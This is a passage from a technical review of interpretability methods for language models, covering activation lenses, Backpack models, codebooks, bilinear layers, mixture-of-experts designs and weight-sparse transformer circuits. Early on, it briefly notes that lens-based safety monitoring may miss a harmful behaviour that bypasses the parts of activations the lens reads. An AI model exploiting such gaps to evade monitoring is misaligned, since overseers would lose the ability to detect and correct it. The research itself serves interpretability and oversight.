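Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In its middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 factual questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus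 4.5. They took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" direction does not seem to work simply by containing "8".

The lens solves some of the problems of a learned dictionary. It has no random seed, its directions are already labeled with words, and it takes one matrix multiplication per layer. But combinations of up to 25 of its directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and some of the rest affects the model's output. In one test, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activations with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model also represents the language in a way the lens does not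 read, and uses that when it writes.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, argues that researchers should expect to find intermediate results in the residual stream, because it is the only route between layers. The review is more cautious about whether these results have all the properties that Anthropic attributes to them. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. Some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. Some ambiguity also remains, because the vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions. The same activation can therefore be decomposed into word directions in many ways, and researchers have to choose a sparse one.

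Anthropic's team does not think that monitoring with the lens would be enough, because a harmful behaviour that had become automatic might bypass the part of the activation that the lens reads. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It fits separate Jacobians to different clusters of activations and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor lists. In their tests, this version found hidden intermediate steps more reliably, but it is still a single linear map at each layer.

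### Poor match or too many matches

An explanation can fail because it does not match the model, or because several incompatible explanations match it equally well. Improving the match does not remove the second problem. In the two-dimensional example, both descriptions of (3, 4) had zero error, so the sparsity penalty was the only basis for choosing between them.

Building structure into a model should help most with the first failure. If the readable units are the model's own, there is no second network to make reconstruction errors, and a researcher who changes a unit changes the real computation. Researchers can still give a unit a wrong or incomplete name, as happened with leaky concepts and SoLU neurons, but they can check the name directly against the model.

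The second failure is harder to fix, since Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits already consisted of the network's own parts. Having fewer parts to choose from might reduce the number of circuits. That network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, which makes 18 connections and 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, ways to choose which to keep. Each connection that training removes halves this number. A hand-built network for the same task needs only six connections, which leaves 64 possibilities. Even then, two algorithms may fit the remaining neurons, unless the designers have also fixed what each neuron means, as in a concept bottleneck.

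Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds can give conflicting accounts of the same language model, and there is no basis in the model for preferring one. Two readable models trained from different seeds might also compute the same answers in different ways, but each account would describe a different model, so an auditor would need only the account of the model in use.

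## 2023 to 2025: language models built from separable parts

SoLU changed only how neurons in an MLP compete with one another. From 2023, several groups made larger changes to language models, splitting part of the computation into pieces that a person can examine and edit one at a time. Their models had between 21 million and 4.1 billion parameters, which was small for the period.

### Backpack language models

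In an ordinary transformer, every layer mixes a word's representation with those of its neighbours, so an edit to what the model associates with "nurse" has different effects in different sentences. Hewitt and his co-authors at Stanford wanted edits that apply everywhere. In the design that Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, proposed, each word in the vocabulary has a fixed set of "sense vectors", usually 16, which are the same in every text. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

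oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

p(next word) = softmax(Eᵀoᵢ)

C(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense vector of the word at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its nonnegative weight in the prediction at position i. The matrix E turns the sum into a score for each word in the vocabulary.

Since the scores are a sum, a sense vector always pushes the prediction in the same direction, and only the strength varies. Suppose one sense of "CEO", at a weight of 1, adds 2 more to the score of "he" than to that of "she". At a weight of 0.5 the difference is 1, which multiplies the odds of "he" against "she" by e, or about 2.7, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Researchers can read a sense vector by listing the words whose scores it raises most. The senses take on their roles in training, without anyone assigning them. One sense of "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "denial", another those of "replication" and "citation",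 and another that of "settled".

The group found that sense 10 of many profession nouns in the Backpack carried a gender stereotype. They gave the model prompts such as "My CEO said that" and measured how many times more likely one pronoun was than the other, with 1 meaning no bias. Deleting sense 10 from the profession words lowered the average from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning the amount removed for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing an estimated gender direction from the same words lowered the average only from 7.02 to 6.72. Editing worked much better in the Backpack but left a good deal of bias, so sense 10 was not the only source. The test was also narrow, with one profession in each prompt.

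In another experiment, the group removed the "Apple" component from each sense vector of "MacBook" and added a matching amount of "HP". The model then continued prompts about the MacBook with fluent text about HP's computers. The group showed samples but did not measure how often the edit worked.

The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, with 124 million in the network that sets the weights and nearly all the rest in the sense vectors. It matched a 124-million-parameter transformer on held-out web text, with a perplexity of 20.1 against 20.2. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) It was better at predicting words that depend on distant context but worse on a test of English grammar, scoring 76.3% against the transformer's 81.9%. The more readable model therefore needed about 37% more parameters, and it trained more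 slowly.

The network that sets the weights is an ordinary transformer, as large as the model the Backpack was compared with. A researcher can see which senses produced a prediction, but not why they received so much weight. For example, "not" cannot alter the sense vectors of "good", so the transformer has to detect the negation and shift weight to other senses, through computations the researcher cannot read. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable and that they believe no architecture is.

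*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the Backpack design to Chinese characters. Gao and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Hewitt and others fine-tuned selected sense vectors to make local corrections to a model. The original paper left open whether the design works at much larger sizes.

### Codebook features

A Backpack leaves its transformer's internal activations as they are. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, changed the activations themselves. They gave a layer a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors called codes, and replaced each activation vector a with the sum of the k codes most similar to it:

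a → c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

A code is either on or off. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, codes are part of the model itself, and a layer with a codebook passes on only codes.

The team added codebooks to finished models and then trained them further. The training loss combined ordinary next-word prediction with a term that kept each sum of codes close to the activation it replaced. Like a post hoc method, this starts with a model that nobody designed to be interpretable, but it ends with a different model that computes with the codes.

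"Codebook Features" first tested its method on a task whose hidden variables were known. An artificial machine moved at random among 100 states, each leading to ten others, and a small transformer with 128 neurons in each MLP layer saw only the digits of the state numbers. With one code active at a time, the later MLP layers had codes for individual states. These codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping in another state's codes moved the model's predictions almost entirely to that state's successors.

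However, the analysed model was much worse at the task than the original. Only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original. Allowing 128 active codes instead of one raised this to 96%, but made the description much harder to read.

Adding codebooks to the larger of the two language models, which had 410 million parameters, raised its loss on Wikipedia text from 2.41 to 2.74 when eight codes were active at each attention head. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks had a loss of 2.72, so the codebooks hurt performance about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. With 64 active codes, the loss was 2.55.

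To steer this model, the team looked for codes that were active on most of a passage about one topic, then switched them on at every word the model generated. The table shows how often the output mentioned the topic, according to a simple word-based test.

| Topic | No steering | One code set in each chosen codebook | All codes set in each chosen codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
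| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

The text usually stayed natural, and often introduced the topic only several words later, where it fitted. The codes clearly affect what the model writes about, but this doesn't show that steering requires codebooks, because other researchers had already steered ordinary models by adding vectors to their activations. Tamkin and colleagues claim, more modestly, that on-or-off codes are easier to find and don't require the user to tune the strength of the intervention.

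Much of the 410-million-parameter model remained hard to interpret. It had codebooks only at the attention heads, so its MLPs still produced ordinary activations. Even at the heads, the weights that turn one set of codes into the next are as hard to interpret as before. A code's meaning can also be hard to guess from the words it is active on. In the smaller model, for example, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" beside it.

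### Bilinear layers

Sense vectors and codes describe what a model represents. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, wanted to read how an MLP computes one feature from others, directly from its weights. In many recent transformers, the MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function σ. A bilinear layer leaves out σ:

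ordinary: g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

bilinear: g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each output of the bilinear layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any output direction that a researcher cares about, the weights give a symmetric matrix Q with one entry for each pair, and standard algebra rewrites the output as a sum of squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

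The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of Q, which are at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue λ is the weight on its eigenvector. The formula is exact for every input. If only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors account for nearly all of the layer's effect on that output.

Pearce and colleagues found a case of this in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters that they had trained on children's stories. One output feature raises the probability of words like "good" after a negation such as "not", if the model was otherwise leaning towards words like "bad". A simplified version has two inputs. Let n be 1 if the current word is a negation, and s be 1 if the model is leaning towards a negative word. Their product can be written as

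2ns = ½(n + s)² − ½(n − s)²

If only one input is 1, the two squares cancel and the output is 0. If both are 1, the output is 2. The real circuit had the same shape, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's stronger activations. The weights here show how the model handles "not", which the word-counting classifier could not represent and a Backpack handles in computations that are not visible in this way.

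The authors say they picked this example because it was clear. They also tested many features in models of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the popular SwiGLU layer. After training for the same time, a bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and a SwiGLU model had a loss of 1.336. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss. Pearce and colleagues also converted a finished model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually flattening its nonlinear function into a straight line during further training. This raised the loss by about 0.05, and the gap was still shrinking when they stopped.

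To use the algebra, researchers need to know which output directions matter. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues took these from sparse autoencoders, so the method has some of the problems of post hoc dictionaries. When they trained one autoencoder 16 times as long as another, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error barely changed. How simple the layer appeared thus depended heavily on the autoencoder used to choose the directions. The algebra also covers only one layer at a time. Two successive bilinear layers contain products of up to four inputs, and six contain products of up to 64, not counting attention.

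### Many small experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Most of the weights g are zero. Companies adopted the design because it lets a model have many parameters but use only some of them on each token. The design might also make models easier to interpret if each expert had one narrow job, but a typical layer has too few experts for that.

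*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of experts in every layer to 262,144. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so *Monet* builds each expert from two interchangeable halves. One version has 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every combination counts as an expert, which gives 512² = 262,144. In the example published with the code, the word "of" activated 11 experts and "County" activated 102.

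Their largest model had 4.1 billion parameters and averaged 51.1% on eight standard benchmarks. An ordinary model with 3.8 billion parameters and the same training data averaged 52.0%. They gave examples of experts with recognizable topics, and reported that they could remove knowledge of particular subjects or languages without degrading general performance. One expert, labelled "chemical compounds", responded to symbols in SO₂ and CCl₄, and also to the F in "Formula F2" in a passage about red algae, where F2 looks like the name of a recipe.

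Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used only eight experts in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, but tried to make the neurons inside them easier to interpret. The experts in their design, MoE-X, use ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and the router favours the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons.

The readability tests used eight-layer models trained on written records of chess games, where the board position provides known concepts. The coverage score measures how well the best single feature for each property of the board detects that property, averaged over all properties. The reconstruction score measures how well the features together recover the board. All the models had nearly the same loss at predicting the game records and used the same number of parameters per token.

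| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Two designs meant to be readable, SoLU and Monet, scored below the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet scored lower because its experts share halves and so cannot operate independently. If a router selects first halves 1 and 2 and second halves 1 and 2, it activates all four combinations, whether or not each is useful. Changing one half also changes all 512 experts that contain it. However, the chess test may not be fair to Monet, which Park and colleagues designed for broad text with far more topics.

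The ordinary mixture of experts already had almost all of MoE-X's advantage in coverage. The further gain in reconstruction came mostly from ReLU, which raised the score to 0.829 without the special router. On web text, the small MoE-X's perplexity was 19.42, 6% higher than the 18.36 of an ordinary mixture of the same size, while a medium version's was 4% lower. In a test with automatic descriptions, the small version's neurons did as well as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. But Korznikov and colleagues found that even a partly random autoencoder can do well on such tests.

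Ordinary mixtures of experts may be easier to interpret than their designers intended. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared them with dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they looked for the single neuron that detected it best. Neurons in experts often detected the concept almost perfectly and consistently outperformed those in dense models. The results were cleanest in models that use the smallest share of their experts per token. An expert model that uses 1 billion parameters per token also outperformed a dense model that uses 7 billion. Whole experts tended to have narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

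These results probably overstate how readable the neurons are. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. They also took the best result from every expert in every layer. More importantly, the test measures whether some neuron detects a given concept, and a neuron could pass while also responding to things outside the 58 concepts.

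### Comparing the designs

Gao and colleagues organize intrinsic designs by five principles. Functional transparency means using operations with a clear mathematical meaning. Concept alignment makes internal variables correspond to concepts people understand. Representational decomposability keeps different kinds of information in separate parts of a representation. Explicit modularization divides the work among distinct modules. Latent sparsity induction encourages an otherwise standard network to use few of its units or connections at a time.

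| Design | Principle | Readable part | Largest model examined | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | Representational decomposability | Each word's sense vectors | 170 million parameters | 37% more parameters |
| Codebook features | Concept alignment | Codes at attention heads | 410 million | Performs like an ordinary model of 160 million |
| Bilinear layers | Functional transparency (see below) | Interactions within one MLP | 335 million | About 6% more data |
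| Monet | Explicit modularization | Experts | 4.1 billion | 0.9 points on benchmarks |
| MoE-X | Explicit modularization | Neurons within experts | 555 million active per token | Perplexity 4% lower to 6% higher than an ordinary mixture |

Gao and colleagues do not mention bilinear layers, but they list the related gated layers under latent sparsity because a gate can suppress parts of the input. Bilinear layers are useful to researchers for their algebra, so they seem to fit better under functional transparency. Gao and colleagues' placement of codebooks is also debatable, because nobody specifies in advance which concepts the codes should represent. People name the codes afterwards from examples, as they do with autoencoder features.

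Sense vectors, eigenvectors and experts are all structural restrictions in Barez and colleagues' sense, so they still need post hoc work. CoCoMix, a 2025 design that Gao and colleagues describe, combines post hoc and intrinsic approaches more directly. It trains a new language model to predict concepts from a sparse autoencoder along with the next word, then feeds the predicted concepts back into the model's hidden states. The quality of the model's explanations therefore depends on the autoencoder's concepts.

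*Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a later project that builds on Monet, reports that the experiments have produced experts specializing in areas such as code and biomedical text. According to the post, they have not yet shown that individual experts have single meanings, that an expert's function explains its effect on the output, or that the design can compete at scale. The post also distinguishes knowing which texts activate an expert from knowing what it computes. For example, an expert that responds to "not" could be reversing the sentiment of the next word or only recording that a negation has occurred.

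A commenter on the post also notes that two units that are each easy to label may have a third meaning in combination. One alone could stand for "dog" and the other alone for "cat", while both together stand for "bird". This problem applies to codebooks as well. The author's models allow up to 12 active experts per layer for each token, so many such combinations are possible. The author proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance would predict. But experts for violins and orchestras would also be active together often, because the topics are related. A better test would be to activate each expert alone and then both together, and see whether the pair has an effect that their separate effects do not explain.

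## November 2025 onward: transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

The designs of 2023 to 2025 gave language models more readable parts but left most of the connections between those parts as dense as before. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so nobody can follow a computation from neuron to neuron, even where some of the neurons have clear meanings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections by training small transformers with nearly all the weights at exactly zero. (Leo Gao, who led the work at OpenAI, is not the Gao who wrote the survey of intrinsic designs.) According to OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the aim was a network in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

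A neuron that can write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream cannot easily spread one concept across many of them. The restriction should also make a model less likely to use several neurons where one would do.

### Training with sparse weights

Each training step has two parts. An ordinary optimizer first adjusts every weight to improve the model's prediction of the next token. The procedure then keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero:

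W ← Topₖ(W + ΔW)

Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. If an unusually large update changes them to 0.9, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the procedure keeps 0.9 and 0.4 and sets the other two to zero. The third connection can replace the second because the optimizer also updates the zero weights.

Training starts with all the weights in use and lowers k steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The training data determine which connections remain. Jermyn and colleagues had also tried networks with few connections, but they removed connections at random before training, and performance suffered.

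The team also limited activations, though much less severely than weights. At many points in each layer, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. A mild limit like this helped, but a stricter one gave a worse combination of performance and readability. One part of the model stayed dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow which.

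Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They were trained on Python code generated by OpenAI's larger models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The team wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must continue with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

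To find the circuit for a task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. A node is one neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one coordinate of the residual stream at a point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a single nonzero weight. These units are much smaller than the whole attention heads in the sentiment circuit of GPT-2 small.

Each node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ, which acts as a switch:

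if τᵢ > 0, the node keeps its activation xᵢ; otherwise it takes its average activation over the training text

The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of a node. A switch jumps from off to on, so it has no useful slope for the optimizer to follow. The team therefore substituted the slope of a smooth curve when calculating the adjustments. They compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

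The same switches apply at every token and to every prompt in the task, so the result describes the whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. This approach also needs no replacement model, because every node and edge belongs to the transformer itself.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. In the reverse test, the team removed a circuit and left everything else intact, and performance on the task collapsed. By these two tests, the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task.

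### Closing a string

The clearest circuit determines how to close a string. It depends on how an attention head selects what to copy. The head calculates a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position so far. It multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into positive shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares.

In these tasks, the string opens with a parenthesis and a quotation mark, which the model receives as one token. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to this token. The first is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Because the head's query at the last position is a positive constant,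 it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to that position, where the model has to produce the closing mark.

With simplified numbers, let the detector be 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and let the query be 6. The opening mark then gets a share of

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) ≈ 0.98

If a double quotation mark has the value +1 and a single quotation mark −1, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

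The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all kinds of code. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query, so treating the query as constant is a good but imperfect approximation.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team thinks that is few enough that somebody could have found the mechanism by following edges, without knowing the task in advance. One node in the circuit also kept its meaning throughout the training text. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The team picked this node as an unusually clean example and says some of the others have less consistent meanings.

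### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The model needs some measure of how many lists are open. Its circuit begins with a detector for opening brackets. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so it outputs the detector's average:

depth signal ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

A head two layers later acts as a threshold and raises the score of "]]" if the signal is high enough.

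This is a poor way to count, because the signal depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. With ten tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly in both cases. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, the signal falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one list. A stray opening bracket in a comment can cause the opposite mistake. If the text before the end of a flat list has 12 tokens, and the stray bracket brings the number of opening brackets to two, the signal is 0.17 and the model closes two lists.

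Gao and colleagues found both failures in the full model, with no nodes removed. The errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the depth signal, and dense models of similar ability made errors on long lists too. These results are better evidence for the circuit than its size or task loss, because the team used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs that had played no part in finding it. They don't establish that the dense models also take an average, since a different mechanism might be sensitive to length in the same way.

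The bracket circuit is less tidy than the string circuit. In its simplest form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but another 283 edges connect its channels to the rest of the network. The team also left out some seemingly redundant attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. One attention layer, for example, mainly amplified the depth signal from an earlier layer. Replacing its contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the model's loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when the contribution was deleted. The team doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

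The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The third tracks the type of a variable. When the code creates a variable called "current", one head copies the name to the token that shows its type. When "current" appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. The researchers describe this account as partial.

### Whether the circuits match the model

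Pruning looks for a set of nodes that performs a task, which may differ from the set the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this possibility on a separate group of two-layer models, which were trained on simple English stories and kept between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of their weights. The main result mostly replicated. On two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin.

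But the pruning method also found circuits for a nonsensical task. Drori set the task of predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although the model would have had no reason to learn this rule. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10. Choosing which nodes to keep is itself a powerful kind of training. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from a model with 10,000, and a few may happen to give the required answers once everything else is switched off.

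Even on sensible tasks, pruning sometimes changed what the remaining nodes did. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the sentence in the full model, but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit still got the right answer, but only because the remaining value nodes were almost inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

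The most serious failure was on new inputs. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to refer to the first name. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, a circuit can succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and gave the wrong pronoun almost every time the names had the same gender.

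Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Because of this difference in method, the results don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. Drori draws a conclusion only about the pruning method, not about whether sparse training is a good idea.

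Layer normalization, which had let features past SoLU, also caused trouble here. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization scales it up again, so a few remaining nodes can have far more influence than they had in the full model. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another. Another commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because certain other nodes are missing would fail this test.

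Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were not fully faithful. They compared the circuits with a standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, swapping two activations that an explanation treats as equivalent should not affect the result, and neither should replacing the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with any other value it normally takes. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second was much harder to satisfy than a test that uses averages. Many activations also carry information in their strength, as the depth signal does, so knowing when a node is active is not enough to explain it.

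### One weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one recognizable use across all the text a model normally sees. They set each weight in their sample to zero in turn and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read them and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short programs, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

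Two checks decide whether a description is good. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss and L₋ its loss without the weight. L_in is the loss when the weight works only where the description applies, and L_out the loss when it works only where the description does not apply. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The description covers most of the places where the weight matters. To pass, a description must have a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it must apply to no more than half of all tokens.

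Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested an OpenAI model with about 99% of its weights at zero, one sparse and one dense model from Drori's work, and the small ordinary language model Pythia-70m. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten further pieces of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text as the description | New text | Ten new texts, reliably |
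|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strictest measure gives the lowest numbers but the widest gap between sparse and dense models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference version of the study, reports the figures in the middle column, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The preprint's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The rates also varied by as much as 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

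Part of the gap may come from how easy the effects are to measure. Removing one of the millions of weights in a dense network usually changes the loss so little that random variation hides any pattern. Sparse models had many more weights with a large individual effect, and about a quarter of those passed the strictest test. This still helps anyone who wants to study or edit single weights, but it does not prove that the weights in dense models have no meaning.

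One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine input weights. Describing each weight separately revealed distinctions that the label "detects digits" left out, including those between one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

The method identifies when a weight matters but not what it calculates, and most descriptions are lists of tokens. The programs could not easily express conditions such as being inside an open string, so some weights may have failed because their role was hard to write down. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as interpretable, so they can say that the great majority of the parameters have explanations. Zero weights have no effect, but counting them does not explain anything the model does. On the strictest measure, 85% of the OpenAI model's nonzero weights still lack a reliable description.

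### Capability and compute

Gao and colleagues studied the loss in capability from zeroing weights by varying the number of nonzero weights and the total size of the model separately. With the total size fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model made better predictions with smaller circuits. It has the same number of connections but more possible places to put them, and each neuron gets fewer. Training for longer improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

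However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same capability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips gain little from skipping the multiplications by zero, because they get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fit into such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense blocks, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. Training also has to compute updates for the zero weights, since any of them might become nonzero.

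The team thinks better software could make these models more efficient, but does not expect scattered weights ever to be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips. It concludes that training frontier models this way is infeasible. Instead, it would like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the hope that the patterns in their circuits also occur in larger dense models. As limited evidence for this, the team reports that mostly the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict.

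Larger models may also bring back some of the complexity. On harder tasks, the existing models still spread concepts over several nodes that also have other functions, and a detailed circuit for a complicated behaviour could be enormous. OpenAI says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. The 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still calls it a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

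### Sparse activations at lower cost

Another option is to keep all of each neuron's connections but let very few neurons be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories. Each MLP layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 with the largest activations pass anything on.

In the readability test, a language model described a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to pick out other passages that activated it. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. A dense model with layers as wide as the sparse model's scored 67%, so most of the gain came from the limit on active neurons.

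The team trained 35 models with different widths and limits. Their formula for the results implies that a model can go from 64 active neurons to 8 without losing performance if its MLP layers become about 2.3 times as wide. This adds far less overhead than sparse weights do, though nobody has tested the formula on larger models or more varied text.

The circuits are also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the model's probability for "eat". On 14 of 15 other prompts, the team reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. But each circuit covers a single prompt, so it may reflect accidents of wording that OpenAI's task circuits would have to average out. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, which still have dense connections to the residual stream, and they do not explain the attention heads. Removing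 the 11 neurons for "eat" left about 20% of the original probability, which suggests that other neurons could partly replace them.

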